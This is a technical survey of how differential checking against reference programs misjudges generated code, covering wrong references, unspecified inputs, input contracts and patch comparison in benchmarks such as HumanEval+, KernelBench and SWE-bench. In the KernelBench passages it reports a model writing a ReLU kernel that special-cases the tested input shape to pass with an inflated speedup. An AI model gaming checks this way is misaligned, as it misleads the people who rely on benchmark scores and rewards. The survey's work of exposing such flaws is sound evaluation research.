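# Reference-Implementation Failures in Differential Checking of Generated Code

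## Judging a program by comparison with a reference

Differential checking judges whether a program works without anyone having to read it. The program being judged, called the candidate, runs on the same inputs as a trusted program, called the reference, and a fixed rule compares their outputs. Researchers rely on this method to judge code written by large language models. A benchmark combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of tasks a model solves. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, the verdicts serve as rewards, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the rewarded ones. People check few of these verdicts individually, so a fault in the comparison carries over into the score or the trained model.

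The method is older than language models. McKeeman (1998) described it in *Differential Testing for Software*, drawing on work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. His team generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers. If the results differed, or if one compiler crashed or never finished, the tester had a case worth investigating. Most tests find nothing, but that is acceptable because running them takes much less effort than working out by hand what each program should print. McKeeman called evaluating the result of a test the "ugliest problem in testing".

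A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys attempts to solve it. One old approach is to use a second program as the oracle. Barr and colleagues call this a pseudo-oracle, an alternative version of the program produced, for example, by a different team or in a different language. Independence matters because two teams working separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

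In McKeeman's practice, a difference between compilers' results started an investigation. Software cut the test program down to a few lines, and then a person examined it. Most of the bugs turned out to be in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. McKeeman also noted that two results can differ and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. These problems did little harm because a person checked the difference before drawing a conclusion. Automatic benchmarks and training runs omit this check. If the outputs differ, they count the candidate as wrong, regardless of which program made the mistake.

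Checkers compare a program's output with a reference's mostly because the alternatives are worse. Comparing the program's text with a known solution fails because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) make this point against text-similarity scores in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, and add that formal proof is hard even in narrow domains, let alone for arbitrary problems. The remaining option is to run the code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend execution as the main reward wherever a task has a usable oracle, both for writing code from a description and for translating it between languages.

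Judging a program by running it requires correct outputs to compare against. Writing these by hand is slow, and HumanEval, a popular set of Python tasks with hand-written tests, has fewer than ten tests per task on average. A reference implementation can produce an output for any new input by being run once.

### The four parts of the check

The check needs an input, a reference, a candidate and a comparator, which is the rule or program that decides whether two outputs count as the same. The comparator may require identical text, allow numbers to differ by a small tolerance, or rely on a checker, a task-specific program that tests whether an output is valid for its input. The specification, meaning what the task asks for in words or otherwise, is separate from all four.

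Write F for the reference, C for the candidate, K for the comparator and x₁, …, xₙ for the inputs. The usual reward is then:

R(C) = 1 if K accepts the pair F(xᵢ), C(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n, and R(C) = 0 otherwise.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a standard reward for code, with plain equality as the comparator. The paper defines the reward over an "assumed ideal test suite", so its soundness depends on that assumption. The formula doesn't include the specification, which affects the reward only through the people who picked the inputs, wrote the reference and chose the comparator. If one of them misread the task, the formula rewards programs that match the misreading.

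The words "for every" matter too. A candidate that gets 99 inputs out of 100 right earns the same 0 as one that crashes at once, and adding a test can only turn a 1 into a 0, never the reverse. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, independently of the other tests. With 10 tests the correct program loses its reward about 10% of the time, and with 100 tests about 63% of the time. Now take a faulty program that each test has a 1% chance of exposing. It slips past 10 tests about 90% of the time and past 100 tests about 37% of the time. So a bigger test suite catches more bad programs and also throws out more good ones, unless the tests themselves are right. (Real tests are not independent, since one bug in a reference can spoil a whole family of inputs, so the percentages are only a rough guide.)

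### Live references and recorded outputs

The reference can run alongside the candidate during the check, or it can run once in advance and the benchmark stores its answers as expected outputs. A live reference can produce answers for inputs nobody anticipated, but if its output varies from run to run, the verdict can vary too. Recorded outputs don't change, but they preserve anything wrong or accidental about the run that produced them, and they cover only the stored inputs.

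McKeeman suggested storing outputs this way for regression tests, which flag changes between versions. He saw no harm in a wrong stored result, because it did not make the compiler any worse. That reasoning fails when a reward depends on the stored result, because a wrong result then denies every correct candidate its reward on that test.

Three settings recur in the research on these failures, and they differ in how they use the reference.

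Programming-contest problems describe a task in words and come with tests, each pairing an input with its recorded expected output. Xu and colleagues trained on 6,318 of the 25,433 such problems in the TACO collection, keeping only those with adequate tests and at least one Python solution that passes all of them. That solution then serves as a reference for any new test.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 250 tasks that ask a model for a faster version of some code in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The candidates are mostly kernels, low-level programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The benchmark runs the PyTorch code alongside each candidate on five random inputs and compares their outputs. These outputs are arrays of floating-point numbers, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues,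 2026) set at 10⁻³ for 32-bit numbers.

C-to-Rust translation replaces old C code with Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and uses the original C program as the reference. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) store the expected printed output, error output and return code for each test, and replay the tests against the C program to confirm that they match. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) instead ran the C program alongside released translations and compared every output. Differences counted only on inputs where the C program showed no undefined behaviour, meaning actions for which the C standard prescribes no result.

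### False acceptance and false rejection

The check can accept a candidate that violates the specification (a false acceptance) or reject one that meets it (a false rejection).

Both definitions refer to the specification, not the reference. If "correct" meant "matches the reference," the reference itself would be correct by definition, and an exact comparison could never wrongly reject a candidate.

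Barr and colleagues put the same distinction formally. Let a stand for what a test fed to the program and what came out, and let D(a) be true if the oracle accepts it. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. Then D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). A false acceptance breaks soundness and a false rejection breaks completeness. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot, in general, have both properties. (The vocabulary is a bit treacherous here. Xu and colleagues call a test sound if it agrees with the reference solution, which is only as good a guarantee as the solution is.)

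A test based on a reference program can accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list without changing the original. If somebody copies the test from a program that sorts the list in place, the test can accept the violation it should catch. If the test requires a particular order among items with equal keys, it may reject a correct program, because the task doesn't require that order. Agreement with a reference shows only that the candidate matched it on the inputs tested. As Liang and colleagues explain, inferring correctness also requires assuming that the reference satisfies the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour.

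False acceptances also happen when the reference and the comparator are both correct but the tests lack an exposing input, one on which the faulty candidate visibly differs from correct behaviour. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's standard random inputs lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had written a ReLU kernel that returns the input untouched if it has the shape used in the test. The kernel passed with a reported speedup of 374 times, although negating the inputs is enough to expose the fault.

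### A worked example

Problem 58 in HumanEval is to write a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. A correct reference in Python could be `sorted(set(a) & set(b))`, which returns `[5, 9]` for the lists `[9, 5, 2]` and `[5, 7, 9]`.

Liu and colleagues show a solution by ChatGPT that finds the right elements but converts them to a set in its return statement. A Python set does not preserve order, so the result may be unsorted. The solution still passes HumanEval's own tests.

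Tests can miss this bug because some small sets come out in sorted order by chance. The standard Python interpreter keeps a small set in a table of eight slots. It puts a small positive whole number in the slot that matches its remainder on division by eight, if that slot is free, and later reads the slots in order. The elements 2 and 5 come out as `[2, 5]`, which is sorted, but 5 and 9 come out as `[9, 5]` because 9 leaves a remainder of 1. Any input whose common elements are 5 and 9 is therefore an exposing input for this candidate. When Liu and colleagues added tests with EvalPlus, their framework for generating new inputs, the overall pass rate on this problem fell by 28.5%.

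The check works here because the reference is correct, the input is sensible and the comparison is exact. `[5, 9]` does not equal `[9, 5]`, so the candidate gets 0. A fault in the reference, the input or the comparison can make the result wrong.

Comparison with a reference can reject a correct program when the input is outside the task's intended domain. Suppose both programs receive the lists `[1, "a"]` and `["a", 1]`. Python cannot order a number against a string, so the reference stops with an error, while a candidate that sorts elements by their printed form returns `[1, "a"]`. The candidate fails because the results differ, although the task does not specify how to handle mixed lists. If the intended domain is lists of numbers and the candidate handles those correctly, this is a false rejection. Liu and colleagues discard inputs that violate the reference's preconditions (the conditions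 its arguments must meet) for this reason.

The candidate's output may vary between runs. By default, Python picks a new random seed for hashing text each time it starts, so the order of a set of words can change. If the common elements are "fig" and "plum", the unsorted candidate returns them in alphabetical order in about half of its runs. Each of those runs is a false acceptance, and running the same code again may lead to a rejection. If the task had allowed any order, the same variation would have caused false rejections under exact comparison.

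Suppose the benchmark's maintainer wants to ignore order and sorts both outputs before comparing them. This is normalisation, which means rewriting outputs into one standard form. McKeeman similarly printed floating-point results to only a few significant digits because rounding differences did not interest him. Here, sorting turns `[9, 5]` into `[5, 9]`, so the outputs match and the faulty candidate receives the full reward. The same comparator would be correct for a task that permits any order.

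Finally, if the reference omits the sort, it reads `list(set(a) & set(b))` and returns `[9, 5]` for the common elements 5 and 9. A candidate that sorts correctly then fails, and a candidate with the same omission passes, so one missing call causes both kinds of error. Generating more inputs doesn't fix this, because the same faulty program produces every expected output.

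## Reference programs that are wrong

Because the reference in the last example was missing a sort, the check rejected a correct candidate and accepted one that was missing the same sort. Both errors can occur whenever a task has one right answer and the reference gives a different one.

Adding tests makes the false rejection more likely. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen input hits the fault, meaning that the reference gives a wrong output for it. A correct candidate passes one test with probability 1 − q and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. It therefore fails with probability

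1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of rejecting a correct program is about 63%. With HumanEval's average of 9.6 tests per task, the same fault would give a chance of about 1%. HumanEval+, the enlarged version that Liu and colleagues built with EvalPlus, averages 764 tests per task, which raises the chance to about 53%. A candidate whose only fault is an exact copy of the reference's will pass regardless of the number of tests.

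What the 63% means depends on where the inputs come from. If the benchmark draws new inputs for every candidate, a correct program fails 63% of its checks. If it stores one set of tests for good, chance enters only once, when somebody generates the set. Either the set contains an input that hits the fault, in which case every correct candidate fails every time, or it doesn't and the fault does no harm. So 63% is then the chance of ending up with a task that no correct program can pass. (EvalPlus makes many of its inputs by changing earlier ones slightly, so they may hit a fault many times or not at all.)

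### Wrong references in HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval had so few tests that errors in its reference programs mattered little at first. A reference could mishandle empty lists without affecting any verdict if no test used an empty list. That changed in 2023, when Liu and colleagues used the references to produce expected outputs for large numbers of new inputs. They already warned in the first version of their paper that the references could give wrong outputs on inputs beyond the original tests.

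To find such errors, they wrote their own solution to each of the 164 tasks and compared it with the original on the generated inputs. The final version reports 18 defective references, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three ran slowly on inputs of reasonable size. A slow reference may never give a wrong answer, but if it times out, there is no output to compare with the candidate's.

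HumanEval problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original reference rejects a date if `month == 2 and day < 1 or day > 29`. This condition was presumably meant to apply only to February, but Python applies `and` before `or`, so it rejects every day above 29 in every month. EvalPlus generated the input `12-31-1999`, which the reference wrongly rejects. None of the benchmark's own tests had exposed the error.

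This fault affects every date that falls on a 30th or 31st. The task allows 29 days in February, so these dates make up 18 of the 366 valid combinations of month and day, and q is about 5% for a random valid date. A correct solution would fail at least one of 10 tests on random valid dates about 40% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 92% of the time.

Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the references for HumanEval+, but the rewritten programs still needed repairs. The project's update notes, as copied in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *evalplus*, list a release that corrected references or preconditions for eight HumanEval tasks. A later release fixed the oracle for problem 32.

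The project also enlarged MBPP, a collection of short crowd-sourced Python problems, into MBPP+. In April 2024 the maintainers removed "some broken tasks", cutting MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378, and told users to expect pass rates to rise by about four percentage points. A model that scored 75% on the 399 tasks would gain about that much if it had failed all 21 removed tasks. The maintainers' notes don't give a reason for each removal, so some of the 21 may have had bad tests rather than bad references. In June 2024 the maintainers improved the references for three more tasks.

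HumanEval's problem 32, which asks for a root of a polynomial, appears in the notes of three releases. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) still had to exclude it, along with MBPP's problem 590, from the 542 tasks of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ because both reference programs failed their own hidden tests. The exclusion applies to one test harness, so the failures may come from how it compares numbers rather than from the programs themselves.

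### Audits of newer benchmarks

The easiest check on a reference is to run it against its own tests. *CodeAssay* (2026), which describes a code-generation benchmark and its audit, reports seven references that fail or contradict their own tests. Another five had a security flaw that the auditors could reproduce. A candidate without such a flaw could well differ from the reference on a hostile input and be marked wrong. Inadequate tests were a much more common problem than failing references. The auditors rated 111 of 138 cases as needing revision or rejection because of inadequate tests.

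*SciCode-Verified* (2026) applies the same check to SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. The auditors ran each problem's reference against its own tests. The defects they recorded included expected outputs that were wrong or that nobody could reproduce. An independent reviewer then had to reproduce each defect and try to refute the proposed fix. SciCode splits problems into subproblems that build on one another, so repairing one could require changes to others. In problem 13, one correction led to a redesign of the tests for six later subproblems.

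For five SciCode subproblems, byte-identical reference code produces different expected outputs in a modern software environment than it did in an older one. A correct candidate running on current libraries would then be checked against outputs from the old installation.

Passing tests is weak evidence that a reference is correct if the reference produced those tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives examples from benchmarks in which a language model applies written rules to a case and a program computes the reference answer. The model submits an answer instead of a program, but a fault in the reference has the same effect as it does in checking generated code. In RuleArena Tax, one line of the calculation cannot fall below zero under the instructions, but the reference program omits that floor. Adding the floor and recomputing the totals changed 27 of 300 reference answers.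 In OpenExempt, a benchmark about protecting property from creditors, one reference answer allocates $8,200, which is more than the maximum the same benchmark reports. Running the valuation code again reproduces both figures, so getting the same output twice is not evidence that the code is right.

Wrong acceptances are harder to find than wrong rejections, because nobody complains when code passes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) provides rare direct evidence of them by auditing a benchmark in Lean, a programming language with machine-checked proofs, where the references are formal specifications rather than ordinary programs. The audit flagged 81 reference specifications as flawed. AI agents proved only a few of their own specifications equivalent to a flawed one. In those cases, they had repeated the same bug, reused the same faulty helper function, or written a specification that,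 like the reference, nothing could satisfy on some input. Comparing specifications also exposed more errors than asking the agents to prove a program correct. During the proof task, they reported a faulty reference in only 39 to 44 cases.

### References that always output zero

A reference can also make a task trivial. Each of the 100 problems in KernelBench's Level 2 is a chain of operations that a candidate should carry out faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues found that the PyTorch code for three of them, numbers 23, 80 and 83, outputs zero for every input.

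Problem 80 multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and takes the largest value in each row, which leaves one number per row. It then subtracts the row's mean. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the subtraction always gives 0, and the last operation, GELU, leaves 0 unchanged.

In problem 83, the code runs a convolution and a normalisation, then replaces every positive value with zero. Next it forces all values into the range from 0 to 1, which raises every negative value to zero, so all the values are now zero. The final operation, dropout, sets values to zero at random and leaves existing zeros unchanged, so the output is always all zeros.

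Problem 23 normalises the values in groups by subtracting each group's mean, so every group sums to zero, and then averages all the values. With PyTorch's default settings, the result is zero, apart from a tiny rounding error that may remain but is within the tolerance. The normalisation can also rescale and shift each channel by learned amounts, which the default settings don't do. With other scales and shifts the average need not be zero, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the weights make no difference is slightly too strong here.

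A program can therefore pass by returning an array of zeros in the right shape without doing any of the computation. GPT-5.5 did this on all three problems and recorded speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Zhang and colleagues' extra tests, which scale or negate the inputs, cannot catch it because zero is the right answer for those inputs too. If the specification is to compute what the PyTorch code computes, the zeros meet it and there is no false acceptance. The task is still useless as a test of kernel writing, because a kernel with an incorrect convolution would also pass.

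Three such problems, where the speedups come from programs that compute nothing, are enough to distort an average. Without them, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on Level 2 is 0.85, so its kernels are slower than PyTorch on average. Including them raises the mean to about 0.98, nearly level with PyTorch.

These references are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran all 250 references with three random seeds on each of four versions of the inputs: the standard values, and those values tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs flipped. They looked for outputs that never changed. Testing on the standard inputs alone wrongly flagged some references, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs barely exceed rounding noise. Only problems 23, 80 and 83 gave constant outputs on all four versions, and Zhang and colleagues dropped them from the benchmark.

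### Requiring several programs to agree

Comparing a reference program's output with that of a second one can guard against errors in either. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Klear-CodeTest* to build a training set of 27,965 contest problems for reinforcement learning. For each problem, a language model writes programs that generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 corner cases. Fu and colleagues then run two existing solutions, both already checked against the problem's original tests, on every input and keep only the inputs for which the outputs match.

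This removes false rejections caused by a mistake in only one of the two solutions, but not the false acceptances caused by the same mistake. If one solution crashes on an empty list and the other handles it properly, the filter discards that input, so a candidate that also crashes on it passes. If both solutions make the same mistake, the filter keeps the input and the wrong expected output.

With a third program, the benchmark can keep the input and use the majority output. Suppose each program is wrong on an input with probability p, independently of the others, and the output is yes or no. The majority is then wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 2.8% for p = 10%. If the three programs are always wrong on the same inputs, the probability stays at 10%, the same as for a single program.

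John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the experiment and repeat it with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). In the original, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking geometric conditions on a set of radar points. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more alongside a reference implementation. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

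Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models in total, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On the million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Even programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

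The main shared mistake affected two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) lie nearly on a line. A circle of radius 2 covers them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. For a given radius of 3, the faulty programs incorrectly find that the points don't fit.

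Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. The remaining failures look like they come from one shared mistake. No group failed more than 419 times, and the published totals are close to what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any two of those 18 in the same group would outvote a correct third program on those inputs.

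*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence than the single missile program, covering 224 contest-style problems, twelve models and five programming languages. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, we would expect FᵢFⱼ/T shared failures if the failures were independent. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share about 1.2 failures. The actual overlap was significantly larger for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and for 72% on edge cases. This is a problem for replacing a reference with a vote, because edge cases are also where references commonly go wrong.

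Nogueira and colleagues then compared the improvement in reliability from voting with what it would be if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that possible improvement and votes among five achieved 44%, raising average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 and 0.91. When all the programs came from the same model, as they would if a benchmark builder asked one model for several solutions, the shares fell to 27% and 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

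### Using disagreement to find errors

Unlike a vote, disagreement between programs can be useful without producing the right answer. If a task has only one correct output for an input and two programs give different outputs, at least one program is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to relate disagreement to error. It defines a model's incoherence on a task, I, as the probability that two programs the model writes independently give different outputs on a random input. The model's error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. It follows that I ≤ 2E, so any disagreement proves that the model makes errors on the task.

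Programs can agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake. Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On the tasks with no disagreement, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Comparing more programs reveals more errors, but the gains shrink. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

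Valentin and colleagues identified the tasks with errors by comparing the programs with the benchmarks' own references, and they acknowledge that a reference may be incorrect. If all ten programs are right and the reference is wrong, the programs agree with one another but differ from the reference, so the task counts as an error that disagreement missed. Some of the missed third could therefore be faults in the references rather than mistakes that the models share, and the published rates don't separate the two.

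Human review would probably help when programs from different models agree with one another and all contradict the reference. Either the programs share a mistake or the reference is wrong, and a person can find out which by working through one input. Problem 124's faulty reference would surface this way, because most programmers and most models would treat 31 December as a valid date. The circle mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment is a harder case, because the reference was right and a large group of programs was wrong. Replacing the reference with the popular answer would have introduced an error.

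Agreement with the reference can mislead a reviewer too, since everyone may have misread the task in the same way. Working out the answers again without seeing the reference is a partial defence. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), twelve language-model agents did this for six scenarios of a decision-making benchmark, using only the public rules and questions. Under its default reading of the rules, each agent matched the reference on all 60 decisions in its scenario. Other agents compared the reference code with the rules and confirmed no wrong answers, but they found three ambiguous rules, which the benchmark's builders clarified with a sentence each. *StreamDecisionBench* notes that language-model auditors may have the same blind spots as the reference. Human reviewers may share blind spots too, since Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still failed on the same inputs.

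## Inputs and behaviour the specification leaves open

Even a correct reference can cause correct candidates to be rejected. A task description usually leaves the behaviour for some inputs unspecified, but a program does something on every input, even if it only crashes. Whoever wrote the reference therefore chose a behaviour for the unspecified inputs, often without noticing, and an exact comparison requires candidates to match it.

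Liu and colleagues list vague descriptions among the common weaknesses of code benchmarks. A description may omit which inputs are legal (only positive integers, for instance) or how the function should handle exceptions. Capable models then appear to fail the task because their code is based on a different interpretation of it than the tests are.

If a specification leaves even a few choices open, the tests can reject most correct programs. Suppose 70% of correct programs make the same choice as the reference on each open question. If the tests depend on three such questions and the choices are independent, only 0.7³, or about 34%, of correct programs pass.

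### The median of an empty list

Take the task "return the median of a list of numbers" and this reference:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The candidate does the same calculation but begins with `if not xs: return None`, so it returns `None` for an empty list. Both programs return 2 for `[3, 1, 2]` and 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`.

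For `[]`, the length is zero, which the reference treats as even, so it looks up the item before position 0. No such item exists, and Python raises an `IndexError`. The candidate returns `None`. The comparator rejects the pair because the results differ, and under the usual all-or-nothing reward the candidate gets 0 for the whole task. This is a false rejection, because an empty list has no median and the task doesn't specify how to handle one.

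Nor is there a convention that the candidate should have known. Python's standard library raises an error here. MarkLogic's *math:median*, a function in a database's query language, returns an empty sequence, and a JavaScript version hosted by Deno returns NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". (A reference that returned NaN would cause a further problem, because NaN does not equal itself. Under plain equality, even a candidate that also returned NaN would fail.)

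The same few lines leave other questions open. A candidate might raise a `ValueError` for the empty list, and a comparator that requires the same type of error as the reference would reject it. For the list `[1e308, 1e308]`, the reference adds the two numbers before halving. The sum exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the result is infinity. A candidate that halves each number first returns 10³⁰⁸, which is the true median. The reference is wrong if the task was meant to cover numbers that large; otherwise, the input is unfair.

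The task may also leave side effects and ties open. In the earlier example of sorting a list, a candidate that calls `xs.sort()` reorders the caller's list, and a comparator should reject it for this only if the task forbids the change. A tie occurs if the task is "return the most common value" and the input is `[1, 1, 2, 2]`, where 1 and 2 are equally correct.

### Input contracts

EvalPlus enforces a task's preconditions with an input contract, a set of Python assertions such as `assert n > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+. For the task of computing a median, `assert len(xs) > 0` excludes the empty list as an input.

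EvalPlus applies the contract while it generates inputs, so only inputs that satisfy the contract become tests. ChatGPT first writes seed inputs after seeing the reference and a few example inputs. EvalPlus then picks an input at random and alters it according to its type. It increases or decreases a number by 1, and it removes, repeats, inserts or replaces items in a list. An empty list can therefore arise by chance, for example when EvalPlus removes the only item of `[7]`. EvalPlus checks each new input against the contract and discards it if an assertion fails. Otherwise the input joins the pool, where EvalPlus may alter it again.

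The candidate has to match the reference only on inputs that the contract accepts. Ideally, the contract accepts exactly the inputs that the task is meant to cover. It can do no more than that because it restricts only inputs. To prevent disagreements over ties, for example, it would have to reject every input that contains a tie.

A contract is too weak if it accepts inputs outside D. For example, the assertion `len(xs) > 0` accepts `[2, nan, 1]`. Every less-than comparison with NaN is false, so Python's sort leaves this list unchanged and the reference returns NaN. A candidate that drops missing values first returns 1.5 and fails, although the task description contains nothing about missing values.

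A contract that is too strong hides real faults. Suppose the contract for a median function includes `assert all(x > 0 for x in xs)` because its author considered only positive numbers. A candidate that mistakenly sorts by absolute value passes every test. It returns 2 on `[-5, 1, 2]`, where the median is 1, but the contract excludes that input. Generating more tests won't help, because the contract rejects any input with a negative number.

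Contracts are hard to get right even for short functions. The EvalPlus update notes on ecosyste.ms list 17 HumanEval+ tasks whose contracts the maintainers corrected over three releases. Four of those tasks (0, 3, 9 and 148) needed their test cases corrected in a later release. One likely reason is that the stored tests still contained inputs generated under the old contracts.

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to check the contracts of 542 tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ against the task descriptions. The model rated 88.04% of the contracts consistent with the task, which leaves about 65 that were not. It checked whether the assertions reflected constraints that the task states or implies. A contract with a missing assertion could pass that check, so the count of 65 may understate how many contracts are too weak.

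Lim and colleagues also tested generated code on the inputs that contracts normally remove. A task with n assertions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of violated assertions, and they used a constraint solver to look for an input for each. They kept an input only if the reference ran normally with its assertions switched off and failed the intended assertion with them on. The empty list would not qualify for the median, because the reference crashes on it either way. Code that five models wrote from the standard prompts rejected none of these inputs.

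The 0% is less serious than it looks, because a task that says "given a list of positive numbers" tells the programmer what input to expect but doesn't clearly ask for a check. Still, the result shows that tests with contract filtering can give no information about input checking. If a task is supposed to include input checking, the benchmark needs tests for it.

### Invalid inputs from language models

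Filtering matters more when a language model writes the test inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, built TrickCatcher, a tool that looks for bugs in programs that pass their existing tests. When they asked a model to write inputs directly from a task's stated constraints, 40.10% of them were invalid. The model had trouble with structured inputs, such as a square matrix whose rows must increase.

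At that rate, a set of ten independently generated inputs would contain at least one invalid input more than 99% of the time. An invalid input does harm only if the reference and the candidate respond to it differently. But when Liu, Chen and colleagues ran an earlier method, which generates inputs directly, on correct programs from EvalPlus, invalid inputs caused about 26 or 27 false alarms per 100 inputs.

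To avoid invalid inputs, TrickCatcher has the model write a program that generates inputs. For a task about three numbers between 1 and 10, the model writes a short Python script that draws three random numbers in that range, which can be run to produce as many inputs as needed. The model has to work out the constraints only once, instead of applying them again for every input. On the same correct programs, TrickCatcher produced no false alarms from invalid inputs. On a set of faulty C++ programs, switching from direct generation to generator scripts raised the share of correct alarms from 47% to 70%, with the rest of the method unchanged.

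The 40.10% figure comes from preliminary experiments, and the paper doesn't name the dataset used. The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, an OpenAI model from early 2024, and current models would probably do better. The zero depends on EvalPlus's own contracts, which Liu, Chen and colleagues used to decide which inputs were valid, so an invalid input that a weak contract failed to reject would count as valid. If the model misreads a constraint when writing a generator script, every input from that script may reflect the error.

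### Comparing generated patches with human ones

Contracts suit small functions with a few arguments. In a large software project, most of what a change should do isn't written down, and it is often unclear whether a difference from the reference is an error.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a Python project and asks for a patch. It then runs the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. Wang and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. They compared the 877 passing patches from three tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, with the developers' patches. Here the developers' patch is the reference and the generated patch is the candidate.

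The PatchDiff method searches for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It first selects up to ten functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. For each function, GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the surrounding code and a record of the calls, and writes ten test files. If the tests fail under both patches, the model gets two rounds to repair them. PatchDiff then runs each promising test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

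PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. One author judged each patch and consulted a second when unsure.

| Verdict on the generated patch | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Undecidable from the available information | 51 | 66.2% |

One incorrect patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In one mode, SymPy rejected ordinary two-dimensional points because a check wrongly found imaginary coordinates in them. CodeStory's patch disabled the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The human patch fixed the check. Half of the 22 incorrect patches also failed existing project tests that SWE-bench doesn't run, so running every test would have caught those errors without comparing the patches with the human ones.

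Of the four correct patches, two differed from the human patch only because the human patch included changes unrelated to the bug. For the other two, the test used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour, as in the empty-list problem.

In a typical undecidable case, saving a figure to a file failed in Matplotlib, a plotting library, because the figure's `canvas` attribute couldn't be saved. CodeStory's patch sets the canvas to `None` on saving and leaves it that way on loading, whereas with the human patch the canvas is still available after loading. The bug report doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available then, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether CodeStory's patch was correct.

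Judging by these numbers, a difference from the reference seems to be poor evidence of an error. If a benchmark rejected all 77 patches, at least 4 of the rejections would be false, and as many as 55 could be. The sample comes from three tools and one benchmark, and PatchDiff's tests are designed to find differences, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary tests. Still, people who had the code, the bug report and both patches could settle only a third of the cases.

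### What to do with a disputed input

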